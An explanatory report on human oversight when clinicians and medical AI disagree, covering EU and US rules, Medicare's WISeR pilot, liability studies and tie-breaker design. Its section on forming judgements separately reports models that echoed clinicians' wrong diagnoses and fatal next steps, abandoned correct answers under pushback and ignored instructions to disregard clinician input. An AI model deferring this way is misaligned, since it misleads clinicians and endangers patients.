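Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, interpret the output correctly and stop the system. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse its output in any particular case. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system, such as a hospital, to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

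Under these rules Dr. Parker could reject the full dose of anticoagulants without consulting anyone first. The Act does not give every member of staff the same power. A hospital that required nurses to get a doctor's approval before overriding a sepsis alert would probably comply, as long as it had chosen that doctor to oversee the system.

The Act does require a second person for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The law can waive this requirement for police and border authorities where it would be disproportionate.

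This check differs from a tie-breaker because both people have to agree with the system. Suppose two physicians would each confirm 90% of an AI system's correct tumour flags and 20% of its false ones. Working independently, they would jointly confirm 81% of the correct flags and 4% of the false ones. Requiring both to agree makes sense when the main danger is stopping an innocent person and doing nothing is fairly safe. In cancer screening, it would prevent many needless recalls but miss more tumours than a single physician would.

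Most AI medical devices count as high-risk. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that a device falls into this category if an outside body has to assess it under existing device law. Some simple devices that manufacturers certify themselves may not count as high-risk. Industry groups wanted device law alone to govern medical AI, but EU legislators refused.

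Amendments to the EU AI Act gave manufacturers more time to comply. They were in force by late July 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 August 2028 as the new deadline for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices. The previous deadline was 2 August 2027. Systems that triage emergency patients are listed separately in the Act and have a deadline of 2 December 2027.

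The rules could change again before then. Taylor Wessing notes that the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to make device law the main framework for medical AI and to apply the AI Act only to a limited extent.

Many systems may also fall outside these rules. Toro-Tobon and colleagues point out that hospitals often build their own emergency risk scores and general practitioners use general-purpose language models, and that both often go unregulated.

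### What professional bodies ask for

The World Health Organization's *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence for Health* (2021) says that people should remain in control of medical decisions and that clinicians should be able to override AI systems. It also suggests that systems could rank several options instead of giving one. For Dr. Parker's patient, a ranked list might have placed a short course of anticoagulants second, which would have made the disagreement look smaller.

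The American Medical Association's 2023 principles call for specified points at which a human intervenes in decisions influenced by AI. Under these principles, the physician should apply her own judgement earlier when the possible harm to the patient is greater. FUTURE-AI, an international guideline on trustworthy medical AI published by Lekadir and colleagues in 2025, also calls for human oversight. Pozzi and colleagues cite both FUTURE-AI and the AI Act as sources of the demand that humans be able to overrule a system, for instance when they cannot verify its output.

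This guidance relies on the treating clinician, and none of it makes a second clinician's decision a general requirement. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that regulators are counting on this clinician to catch the errors of a complex system whose workings she cannot see, even though she is often short of time and attention. The power to override the output does not help the patient if the physician has not noticed that it is wrong.

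Some laws also require review. Since September 2025, Texas has allowed practitioners to use AI for diagnosis if they review the records it creates and tell patients they are using it. The practitioner can do the review herself.

### A right to override

A US bill, the *Right to Override Act* (U.S. Senate, 2025), would protect clinicians who reject an AI system's output. Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in October 2025. Employers would have to let health professionals promptly override an output when they judge, within their scope of practice, that doing so is right for the patient. Employers could not punish an override with dismissal, discipline, worse shifts or a withheld promotion. Penalties would reach $76,987 per violation and ten times that for repeat violations.

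The bill is meant to protect people like the oncology nurse at UC Davis who feared discipline if she overrode a sepsis alert. Its protection would have depended on whether skipping the sepsis protocol was within a nurse's scope of practice, and she and the hospital might well have disagreed about that.

The bill would also stop employers from sharing data on how often a particular clinician overrides the system, except with patients and in legal cases. This would make it harder for managers to pressure clinicians who often reject the system's advice, but it might also make it harder for a hospital to learn whose overrides tend to be right.

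Employers would have to train staff and set up a committee, with at least as many non-managers as managers, to review AI use every quarter. The bill's override policy does not include a second clinician. Modern Action's *Contact Congress about S. 2997* listed the bill as still in committee in 2026. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

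### How an AI-assisted refusal reaches a clinician

American insurers often require prior authorisation, which means that they pay for a procedure only if the physician gets approval beforehand. Medicare, the public insurance programme mainly for people over 65, has traditionally required this for only a few services. In January 2026 it began a pilot called WISeR in six states, covering services that the government considers prone to waste, such as steroid injections for back pain and implanted nerve stimulators. Private companies review the requests with the help of AI.

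CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026), from the agency that runs Medicare, sets out the procedure:

1. The company checks that the pilot covers the patient and the service.
2. The company's software and clinicians compare the medical records with Medicare's coverage criteria. If the request meets them, the company approves it.
3. If it does not, a clinician has to review the request and confirm this before the company refuses.
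4. The physician receives a letter with the reasons. She can resubmit the request as often as she likes and ask for a peer-to-peer review, a conversation with one of the company's clinicians.
5. She can also treat the patient anyway, send in the claim, let Medicare reject it and then appeal.

The treating physician has already recommended the procedure, so a clinician and an AI system disagree whenever the software recommends against it. The company's clinician then acts as a tie-breaker. This resembles Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement, applied to treatment, but it protects patients only from wrongful refusals. CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* states that the aim is to approve requests automatically wherever possible, so a patient may have a useless operation that no reviewer has looked at.

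Other American rules also allow only humans to refuse care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars AI from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may make those decisions, and must first consider the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's own history. The software may not rely solely on data about groups of patients. The law covers only insurers that California regulates, so it excludes many large employers' health plans.

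Medicare Advantage plans, which private insurers run for Medicare, must follow similar federal rules. Before a plan refuses care as medically unnecessary, a physician or other suitable professional with expertise in the relevant field must review the decision. Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* reports that patient advocates accuse some plans of letting AI tools decide alone.

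A rule about who signs a refusal does little to ensure that the person reads the case carefully. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A program flagged claims in which the diagnosis was not on the list accepted for the test, and the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Cigna defended the system as a way to speed up payment for routine tests.

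### Whose side is the reviewer on?

In a WISeR peer-to-peer review, the company has to provide a clinician with expertise in the patient's condition and reach a decision within 24 hours of the conversation. The physician gets the chance to exchange reasons that Kempt and Nagel want a colleague to provide. But the reviewer has to put Medicare's coverage criteria first, and may use specialists' guidelines only where the criteria are unclear. A physician who convinces the reviewer that an injection would help may still get an unfavorable decision if the record does not show what the criteria require.

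The reviewer also works for the company refusing the request, and WISeR companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves when they refuse a service. That share is up to 20%, according to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that sued CMS for records of the pilot. Refusing a $10,000 procedure could therefore earn the company as much as $2,000.

CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several safeguards. A company loses the payment if the physician wins on resubmission or appeal. It receives only one payment per patient for each service and bears the cost of every resubmission. CMS also audits decisions and reduces payments for inaccurate or late ones.

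EFF found in records from the lawsuit that a low quality score cuts payments by only 5–10% (Cohen, 2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*). In the example, the company would still receive at least $1,800. Losing the whole payment is a much stronger deterrent, but it works only if someone contests the refusal.

A reviewer who goes along with refusals she privately doubts will let more errors through, as will a junior tie-breaker who hesitates to contradict a senior. The American Medical Association therefore wants clinicians who review AI-assisted refusals to have no incentive to deny care, and to examine the patient's records before denying it. The rotating referees who examine injured federal employees come closer to this standard.

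### Appeals and external review

The first appeal usually goes back to the insurer. In Medicare Advantage, someone not involved in the original refusal must reconsider it, and if the issue is medical necessity, that person must be a physician with suitable expertise. If the plan still refuses, it must send the case to an outside organisation under contract to Medicare. Further appeals can reach a judge.

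Most people with private insurance can ask for an external review after losing an appeal to the insurer. An independent organisation considers the case afresh. It normally has 45 days to decide, or 72 hours if the case is urgent, and the insurer must accept the result. The insurer generally pays for the review, but federal standards bar it from rewarding reviewers for supporting refusals. An external reviewer is therefore much closer to a neutral tie-breaker than the clinician in a peer-to-peer review, though the process is usually far too slow for a patient with a blood clot.

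The table compares the requirements.

| | Can a human override the AI? | Must a human review its output? | Must a second, independent human decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, medical devices (from August 2028) | Yes | Not every output | No |
| AI Act, remote biometric identification | Yes | Yes, every match | Two people must both confirm a match |
| WHO, American Medical Association and FUTURE-AI | Yes | In general terms | No |
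| Right to Override Act (bill) | Yes | No | No |
| California's SB 1120 | Yes | Before a refusal | Only if the patient seeks outside review |
| Medicare Advantage | Yes | Before a refusal | Only on appeal |
| WISeR | Yes | Before a refusal | Only on appeal |

Appeals against insurers' refusals often succeed, at least in part. The health policy organisation KFF found that Medicare Advantage plans refused 3.2 million prior authorisation requests in 2023, or 6.4% of all requests. Patients and physicians appealed 11.7% of the refusals, and the plans fully or partly reversed 81.7% of those.

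The figure of about 80% doesn't measure how many of all refusals were wrong, because people are more likely to appeal when they have a strong case, and a plan may change its decision because the physician has sent in a missing document. A 2022 report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services is a better guide. Its reviewers examined a random sample of refusals from one week in 2019, whether or not anyone had appealed, and concluded that 13% of the refused requests had met Medicare's coverage rules.

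If the same share applied in 2023, plans would have wrongly refused about 416,000 requests. About 306,000 appeals succeeded that year, and some of those probably concerned refusals that were justified by the documents first submitted. Many wrongful refusals therefore seem to stand because nobody contests them. A health professional should have reviewed every refusal before the plan issued it, so mandatory review evidently misses many errors. Neither set of figures separates refusals that involved AI from those that did not.

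### WISeR after eleven months

Early results from the pilot are poor, at least on speed. Companies are supposed to answer within three days, but EFF found one request that had waited 83 days. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* that CMS wrote to four of the six companies between January and March about backlogs, missing letters and questionable patterns of refusals. In a survey of 16 hospitals in Washington state, approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures that patients used to have within about two weeks.

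CMS required one company, Virtix Health, to submit a plan for correcting its delays. The agency's findings concerned Virtix's operations, not the accuracy of its AI, according to Parker Poe's *CMS Enforcement Action Heightens Scrutiny of AI-Assisted Medicare Reviews* (2026). If a human must review each refusal, having too few reviewers would either delay patients or lead to rushed reviews.

According to EFF, two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the pilot's first three months, and Virtix refused more than it approved. CMS chose the pilot's services because it suspected they were overused, so a high refusal rate could mean that the pilot is working or that it is blocking good care.

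A Washington Post analysis cited by the American Academy of Sleep Medicine (AASM) found that companies in Texas initially approved 62% of requests, rising to 84% after human review. If the increase came from the mandatory check, clinicians reversed about 58% of the refusals the software would have made, so they were not simply rubber-stamping its decisions. But the increase could also have come from resubmissions, in which case much of it may reflect better paperwork.

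In May, the US Government Accountability Office concluded in *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026) that the notice launching WISeR was a rule under that Act, which requires agencies to submit their rules to Congress. In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal the rule. A House committee approved a spending bill that would have defunded WISeR, but the bill stalled. Hanson reports that the temporary law funding the government, and keeping WISeR running, expires on 11 December 2026, so Congress will soon have another chance to stop the pilot.

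### Who is liable when the clinician and the AI disagree?

Malpractice law generally asks whether a physician gave the care that a reasonable physician would have given in the same situation. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen applied this standard to physicians who use AI in the United States. They concluded that liability depends more on whether the treatment was standard than on whether the AI system was right.

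| What the physician did before the patient was harmed | Treatment the patient received | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected correct advice to give standard care | Non-standard | Liable |
| Rejected correct advice to depart from standard care | Standard | Not liable |
| Accepted wrong advice to depart from standard care | Non-standard | Liable |
| Accepted wrong advice to give standard care | Standard | Not liable |

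On this analysis, the safest course is to give standard care whatever the AI recommends. This advice is less useful to Dr. Parker, since the guidelines for small clots allow either option. The safest course could also change if using AI becomes part of standard care, because ignoring the system might then count as negligence.

Jurors may consider whether a physician followed an AI's advice as well as whether she gave standard care. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), 2,000 American adults each read one of four versions of a story in which a patient came to harm. The AI system recommended either standard or non-standard care, and the physician either accepted or rejected its advice. When the system recommended standard care, participants judged the physician more favourably if she accepted the advice than if she rejected it. When it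 recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice gave her no similar protection, even though she had then given standard care. Participants seem to have treated following the AI as a sign of reasonable behaviour in itself.

In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues had American adults read about a radiologist sued by a patient for missing an abnormality on a scan. The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality.

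| Share of participants who sided with the patient | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65% |
| AI also missed the abnormality | 50% | 64% |
| AI found the abnormality | 73% | 79% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but participants blamed her more when an AI system had found what she missed. When the system had missed it too, they did not clearly blame her less than when no AI was used. Telling participants how often the system raised false alarms lowered the figure for the brain bleed from 73% to about half, but made less difference for lung cancer.

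That information matters because a correct AI flag looks more convincing in court than it did in the clinic. The London arbitrators overruled about 25 false flags for every correct one, but a juror who heard about only one of the correct flags might think they had ignored an obvious warning.

Both experiments used short written stories. Real jurors hear expert witnesses and deliberate, and most claims never reach a jury, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often physicians would lose. The differences between versions of the story are more informative.

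The findings of the jury experiments give clinicians a reason to follow AI advice they believe is mistaken. This differs from automation bias because the physician has checked the output and thinks it is wrong. She may order a scan she considers pointless, since a needless scan rarely leads to a lawsuit and a missed cancer often does. Healthy patients would undergo most of these extra scans, because most of the AI flags that radiologists dismiss in screening are false alarms. A British patient panel that reviewed six imagined consultations expected clinicians to be blamed for a bad outcome whether they accepted or rejected the AI's advice, but especially if they rejected it. The jury experiments and the panel establish that clinicians have this incentive, but not how often they act on it.

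### Does asking a colleague help in court?

The physician in charge remains legally responsible after consulting a colleague, but the consultation can help her defence. If a radiologist is accused of missing a tumour and a colleague who examined the same scan also saw nothing, this is evidence that a reasonable radiologist could have missed it. The evidence is stronger if the colleague had not heard the first opinion and recorded her own opinion at the time.

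The consultation can also count against the physician. If her colleague agrees with the AI system and she still rejects its advice, the patient's lawyer can point to two warnings instead of one. A physician worried about liability may therefore prefer not to ask, especially if she expects the colleague to disagree with her. A rule requiring the consultation would take away that choice. Neither jury experiment included a colleague, so they do not show how much a second opinion would affect a verdict.

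The colleague takes on some legal risk too. American courts have usually held that a physician who gives informal advice about a patient she has never met owes that patient no legal duty. In *Warren v. Dinter* (2019), however, the Minnesota Supreme Court allowed a claim against a hospital physician who had only discussed a patient by phone with a nurse practitioner. The court held that he could owe the patient a duty because it was foreseeable that she would rely on his advice. A hospital's official tie-breaker would find it even harder to argue that nobody was relying on her, because her answer settles the disagreement.

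### When patients learn of the disagreement

Patients may find out about a disagreement without anyone explaining it, since many can read their scan reports online. In *Patient Reactions to Artificial Intelligence–Clinician Discrepancies*, Madanay, O'Donohue and Zikmund-Fisher asked 1,606 American adults to imagine that lung cancer screening had found a small nodule. Each participant read one of four reports and chose between an immediate further scan and a repeat scan in six months. The radiologist advised waiting if the risk was "low" (a 1–2% chance of cancer) and having the scan immediately if it was "medium" (5–15%).

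| Report | Agreement with the radiologist (1–6) | Rating of the radiologist (1–10) | Chose the immediate scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone: low risk | 4.57 | 7.45 | 37% |
| Radiologist and AI: low risk | 4.55 | 7.55 | 37% |
| Radiologist: medium risk; AI: low risk | 4.63 | 7.58 | 64% |
| Radiologist: low risk; AI: medium risk | 4.01 | 6.82 | 52% |

Participants thought less of the radiologist for disagreeing with the AI system only when her assessment was less worrying than the system's. Agreeing with it did not significantly benefit her.

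The last column also shows that participants took warnings from both the AI system and the radiologist seriously but gave the radiologist more weight. A warning from the AI system alone raised the share who wanted an immediate scan by 15 percentage points, while a warning from the radiologist alone raised it by about 28.

Participants' general attitudes to medicine also affected their responses. The roughly 40% who usually preferred to do everything possible were especially likely to reject the radiologist's advice when she was less worried than the AI. The 19% who preferred as little treatment as possible objected when she was more worried than the AI, but did not view her significantly more favourably when she was less worried.

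Real patients with a real nodule might react more strongly, and they could ask the radiologist why she disagreed. The written reports gave participants two estimates of their risk and little help in choosing between them. Even so, the results, like those of the jury experiments, suggest that radiologists have a reason to order more tests. A radiologist who dismisses an alarm risks losing her patient's confidence even if she is right, and risks a harsher verdict if she is wrong. Madanay and colleagues did not test whether participants would have trusted the radiologist more if a second radiologist had agreed with her.

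## Which disagreements should go to a peer, and how should the referral be set up?

A second radiologist might both correct the first and reassure the patient, but few hospitals could spare one for every disagreement. A hospital can have a standard protocol for deciding which disagreements to refer, even though Pozzi and colleagues reject one for settling them.

Before referring a disagreement to a colleague, the physician in charge should spend a minute or two ruling out errors and missing information. If, for example, she adds the patient's bleeding history and the system's output changes to match her view, she doesn't need to consult a colleague. She should leave questions about the patient's values to the patient.

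### How large a difference should trigger a referral?

The simplest rule is to refer every disagreement to a peer, but that would send colleagues many disputes that don't matter to the patient. Suppose a hospital admits people with chest pain if their risk of a heart attack is above 15%. If the physician estimates 30% and the system 70%, the patient would be admitted on either estimate. If they estimate 12% and 18%, the gap is much smaller, but the patient would be sent home on the physician's estimate and admitted on the system's. A rule based on what happens to the patient would refer only the second case.

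When a system sorts patients into ordered categories, a hospital can measure a disagreement by the number of levels between two answers. *From Days to Minutes* (2026) describes an AI agent that rates how urgently patients monitored at home need attention. The agent rated 105 cases as more urgent than most human raters had. Two physicians independently reviewed the 17 largest disagreements, those of at least two levels. One upheld the agent's rating in 15 cases and the other in 16, and after discussion they judged none of the 17 ratings too cautious.

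Large gaps were clearly worth a physician's time in this setting. The physicians did not review the smaller gaps, so the results do not show whether two levels is the right cut-off. In 20 of the 105 cases, the agent had detected a decline over several days that a tie-breaker who received only the latest reading would have missed.

A hospital can also refer cases because the stakes are high. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (2026), a third physician reviews every safety requirement, even when the first two agree on it. A reasonable rule for most hospitals would be to refer a dispute when the two answers lead to different actions and at least one could seriously harm the patient.

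### Forming the two judgements separately

A disagreement is informative only if the physician and the AI each reached an answer without knowing the other's. The AI's answer can sway the physician, as Kempt and Nagel fear, but the physician's answer can also sway a language model.

Lopez and colleagues, in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, gave 61 difficult published cases to 21 versions of eight models. Each model first analysed the case alone, then again with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps and an instruction to do its own analysis. When an expert's list included the correct diagnosis, the models included it 20.4 percentage points more often than they had alone, though some of this increase was probably copying. When the clinician's list omitted the correct diagnosis, the models included it 5.4 points less often on average.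 GPT-4o's rate fell by 29.8 points, while Gemini 3 Pro's hardly changed.

The misleading lists also contained harmful next steps, and expert raters judged that some of these could lead to a patient's death. GPT-4o repeated 78% of those potentially fatal steps in at least some of its runs. Gemini 3 Pro, on its higher reasoning setting, repeated 11%.

If a physician types a wrong diagnosis into the chat and the model repeats it as its own, the output falsely confirms the diagnosis, and a hospital that refers only disagreements to a peer will not catch the error.

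Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found signs of the same effect among 70 American clinicians who used a customised version of GPT-4. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI answered first. This rose to 48% when the AI received the clinician's answers first, despite instructions to disregard them.

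Arguing with a model after a disagreement may reveal little about who is right. Lopez and colleagues also challenged each model's diagnosis with clinicians' arguments. GPT-4o switched to the clinician's diagnosis 100% of the time when the clinician was right and 97% when the clinician was wrong, so a switch was almost no evidence of who was right. Versions of GPT-5 with extended reasoning switched about 27% of the time when the clinician was right and 6–7% when the clinician was wrong. A switch by one of these models was therefore some evidence for the clinician, but the models also kept about three-quarters of their wrong answers. Newer models may behave differently, so a hospital should test the one it uses.

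Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's answer first if the model tends to conform to the physician's view, whereas Kempt and Nagel want the physician to commit to an answer first. Software can satisfy both by locking in each answer before revealing the other. If the physician has already shared her view, telling the model that she is unsure of her reasoning helps. When told this, the three models tested listed the correct diagnosis at least about as often as when they worked alone.

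Locking in both answers means the physician has to work through every case before getting any help. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, clinicians who saw the AI's answer first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. But in the second group the AI had received the clinicians' answers, so the trial did not test two independent judgements. A hospital that uses AI only for advice may reasonably show its answer first, but one that relies on disagreements to find errors should keep the two answers apart.

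### What should the tie-breaker know?

A tie-breaker who sees the scan and notes but neither opinion is the most independent, though she may overlook the disputed spot. If she sees both opinions without names, she can check that spot without being swayed by a colleague's rank. Knowing who gave each opinion can also help, because she may know which mistakes the AI system tends to make. In Sossavi and colleagues' mammography experiment, readers corrected somewhat more errors when they knew whose opinion they were reviewing.

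A hospital can get most of these benefits by giving the peer the information in two stages. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) used this method to check decisions about whether patients qualified for clinical trials. A clinician first judged 32 pairs of patients and trials without knowing a reference panel's verdicts, and disagreed with the panel on 15. The clinician then read the panel's reasons and could revise the verdict, stand by it or mark the case as ambiguous, meaning that both answers were defensible.

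The clinician stood by the original verdict in only one of the 15. The panel's reasons may have been good or only persuasive. Because the blind verdict stays on record, someone can check later which they were.

Even a tie-breaker who has seen neither opinion knows that a referred case is disputed, and may look harder for an abnormality than she normally would. The hospital can prevent this by mixing in cases on which the physician and the AI system agreed, and can use her readings of those cases to audit the agreements.

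### Should the ruling bind?

Suppose a department has 20 disputes a day between clinicians and an AI system. The AI is right in 12 and the clinician in eight, and the peer who breaks the tie picks the right side 75% of the time. If the peer's rulings are binding, five disputes end in the wrong decision, compared with 12 if the clinician always prevails. If the rulings are only advice, and clinicians ignore half of those that go against them, between eight and nine disputes end in the wrong decision, so about half of the benefit is lost.

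This assumes that she ignores right and wrong rulings equally often. A physician who knows the patient well may ignore wrong rulings more often than right ones, which is the main argument for leaving the decision with her. She also remains legally responsible, and it would be unfair to make her answer for a treatment she opposed.

Binding rulings suit yes-or-no questions, such as whether to recall a woman after a mammogram, which panels already decide. For treatment, the ruling could be the default, and the physician in charge could depart from it if she wrote down her reason and told the patient about both views. If she could not accept the ruling and the patient preferred it, the tie-breaker could take over as physician in charge.

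### Deadlines and records

Every referral needs a deadline, which can be several days for a disputed screening mammogram but must be less than an hour for a possible stroke. The hospital should decide in advance what happens if nobody replies in time, and it should usually choose the option that is easier to reverse.

The record should include both original judgements, the information each was based on, the tie-breaker's blind opinion and her final ruling with a one-line reason. It should also include the AI system's exact output, because Everett and colleagues found that their system could give different clinicians different suggestions for the same case. Later test results should go into the same record so the hospital can learn how often each side was right.

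The "ambiguous" label is worth keeping as well. Without it, the hospital would count a defensible difference of opinion as somebody's mistake. The label could also help decide whether to tell patients about a disagreement, a question Pozzi and Jongsma leave open. If two treatments are still defensible after the ruling, the patient has good reason to hear about both.

### The case against a human tie-breaker

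A hospital could follow all this advice and still make care worse by involving another human. Ezekiel Emanuel, Abe Baker-Butler, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla argue in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (JAMA, August 2026) that once AI alone is consistently better than humans alone at a task, it is also better than humans and AI together. A human who checks the AI's work will then probably add more errors than she removes.

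In an interview with Ron Southwick, published as *Ezekiel Emanuel* (2026), Emanuel gave the example of an AI that is right 99.9% of the time. In 10,000 cases, it would make 10 errors. A physician who caught all 10 but wrongly overruled one in every 500 correct answers would add about 20 new errors. The weighted voting theorem sets the same limit on tie-breakers.

*When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (Medical Economics, 2026) describes two reviews. One covered 106 experiments, at least 20 of them medical. It found that adding AI improved results when humans were better than the AI, but adding a human made results worse when the AI was better. The other covered 52 clinical studies and found that physicians with AI did no better than the AI alone.

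The article also cites large differences between AI and physicians working separately. OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex cases, while 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a 302-case subset. In a trial with real patients, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, versus more than 56 under standard care.

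Experts are especially prone to reject advice from an algorithm, even after hearing that it is more accurate, so choosing a more senior tie-breaker might make things worse. Physicians may also lose skills as AI takes over routine work, which would make them worse at reviewing the AI even as it improves.

Results described earlier also support the argument. In all six of Berger and colleagues' datasets, the AI alone was more accurate than referral. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI alone scored 87%, slightly above both groups of clinicians who used it, though the difference could have been due to chance.

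In another comparison the article cites, a Microsoft system reached the correct diagnosis about four times as often as physicians on 56 difficult cases. But the physicians had no access to colleagues, textbooks or the internet, so the comparison doesn't measure what a second physician would have added. Emanuel and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence comes from simulated cases, which is why the cardiologist Eric Topol called their claim unproven.

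The physician Sumant Ranji, in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, adds that better performance on a task does not always help patients. He cites a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics in which AI support improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial gave AI support to clinicians, so it does not refute a claim about AI working alone, but it shows why a hospital should measure patients' health as well as diagnostic scores.

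Another reply is that physicians know things about the patient that the AI does not. Under a framework from the American Medical Association (AMA) and the Digital Medicine Society, physicians are responsible for weighing risks against each patient's circumstances and goals. This reply is persuasive in Dr. Parker's case, because she can examine her patient and discuss the earlier trouble with anticoagulants, but less so when a system could get the missing information by asking. In 159 simulated consultations, physician judges rated Google's AMIE system favourably for eliciting patients' complaints 97% of the time, compared with 50% for physicians.

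Accountability, which defenders of human control also appeal to, does not by itself require a second physician for every dispute. Somebody has to answer for a wrong decision, but a hospital or manufacturer could accept that responsibility. According to epocrates, a medical reference service, current rules on payment, regulation and liability are all based on the assumption that a clinician is supervising. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Axios, in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), that physicians have to stay in the loop.

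Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an online clinic that Neal Khosla runs. These investments are a reason to check the evidence carefully, but they don't change the arithmetic. Their argument is strongest for narrow tasks with a measurable result, such as adjusting insulin, and weakest where the decision depends on the patient's values or a physical examination.

### Four zones for clinical tasks

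A hospital can decide separately for each task whether it belongs in a human-led, AI-led, hybrid or disagreement-resolution zone.

| Zone | Who decides | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Human-led | The clinician, with AI supplying information at most | Whether a frail patient should have major surgery |
| AI-led | The AI system, within set limits, while clinicians audit it | Small adjustments to an insulin dose |
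| Hybrid | The clinician, using work that both have contributed | Listing possible causes of an unexplained fever |
| Disagreement resolution | A tie-breaker, when separate judgements conflict | Whether a scan shows a clot |

The last zone suits questions that have a correct answer, where the clinician and the AI system are similarly accurate but make different mistakes. If the system becomes much better than the clinician and the tie-breaker, the task should move to the AI-led zone. If it performs worse on a new scanner or a different group of patients, the task should move back. The hospital therefore needs to keep measuring accuracy after assigning a task.

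Moving a task to the AI-led zone also means that no clinician judges the same cases, so there are no disagreements to reveal a decline. Having clinicians regularly read a sample of cases without seeing the AI's answer would restore that check and help them keep their skills.

### Letting an algorithm choose who decides

Researchers have also trained programs to decide, for each case, whether to use the AI system's answer or hand the case to a human, an approach called "learning to defer". *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes one such program, CoDoC, which bases the choice on the AI system's confidence score. This approach saves more work than a tie-breaker does because only one side has to judge each case. But the program can easily miss an error that the AI system makes with high confidence.

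Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, tested deferral on 324 chest X-rays that radiologists had read both with and without AI help. The AI alone was right 92.0% of the time, radiologists alone 91.9%, and radiologists with AI help 92.3%. A program that chose between the AI and an unaided radiologist was no more accurate than the AI alone. When it could also choose a radiologist with AI help, accuracy rose to 97.5%, and humans handled 38% of the decisions.

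The program did equally well when it knew only which finding was in question, such as a fracture or an enlarged heart. It then had to send every question about the same finding to the same kind of reader. A hospital might therefore get much of the benefit from a printed list that matches each finding to a kind of reader, which is close to assigning tasks to zones.

The result needs testing on more patients. The researchers had to pool different radiologists' opinions of each image, and a pooled opinion may be more accurate than that of the one radiologist on duty. They found similar gains on two larger sets of X-rays, but for those they had to simulate how radiologists would perform with AI help.

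### A written synthesis or another test

A hospital could also set out both views and let the first clinician reconsider. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the AI system produced a table of its own and the clinician's proposed diagnoses, with the evidence for and against each. Clinicians scored 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it gave it second, compared with 75% when they used only ordinary resources such as medical websites. When the AI gave its opinion second, scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12.

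This takes much less effort than calling a colleague, but the system that wrote the critique had also given one of the opinions, so the critique may have been biased toward its own diagnosis. The trial had no group that saw both opinions without a synthesis, so it does not show how much the table added. It used only six written cases, and the system failed to display the table in 10% of the cases where it gave the second opinion.

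A synthesis could still help a tie-breaker if she reads it after recording her own view. She could see at once that the physician and the AI system agree about the clot and differ only about the risk of bleeding.

When the evidence is poor, another test is often better than another opinion. If a tumour left no trace on a mammogram, a third radiologist cannot find it there, but an ultrasound scan might. The test has to be safe and quick enough, and its result has to be able to change the decision. Ordering one only to avoid choosing between two opinions exposes the patient to needless cost and delay.

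Rerunning the AI system is a weaker test, but it takes seconds. Lopez and colleagues ran each case 20 times and kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of the runs. This cut the share of potentially fatal suggestions that the models repeated from 32% to 5%, but it also removed about a fifth of the helpful ones. If a model's output contradicts the physician in only three of 20 runs, the disagreement is probably not worth a colleague's time. Even if it contradicts her in all 20, the model may be wrong, because repeated runs can share the same error.

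### Sorting by risk instead of disagreement

In the Swedish MASAI trial, AI was used to decide which mammograms needed a second reader before any human had read them. The system scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

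Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, report the final results for almost 106,000 women.

| | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

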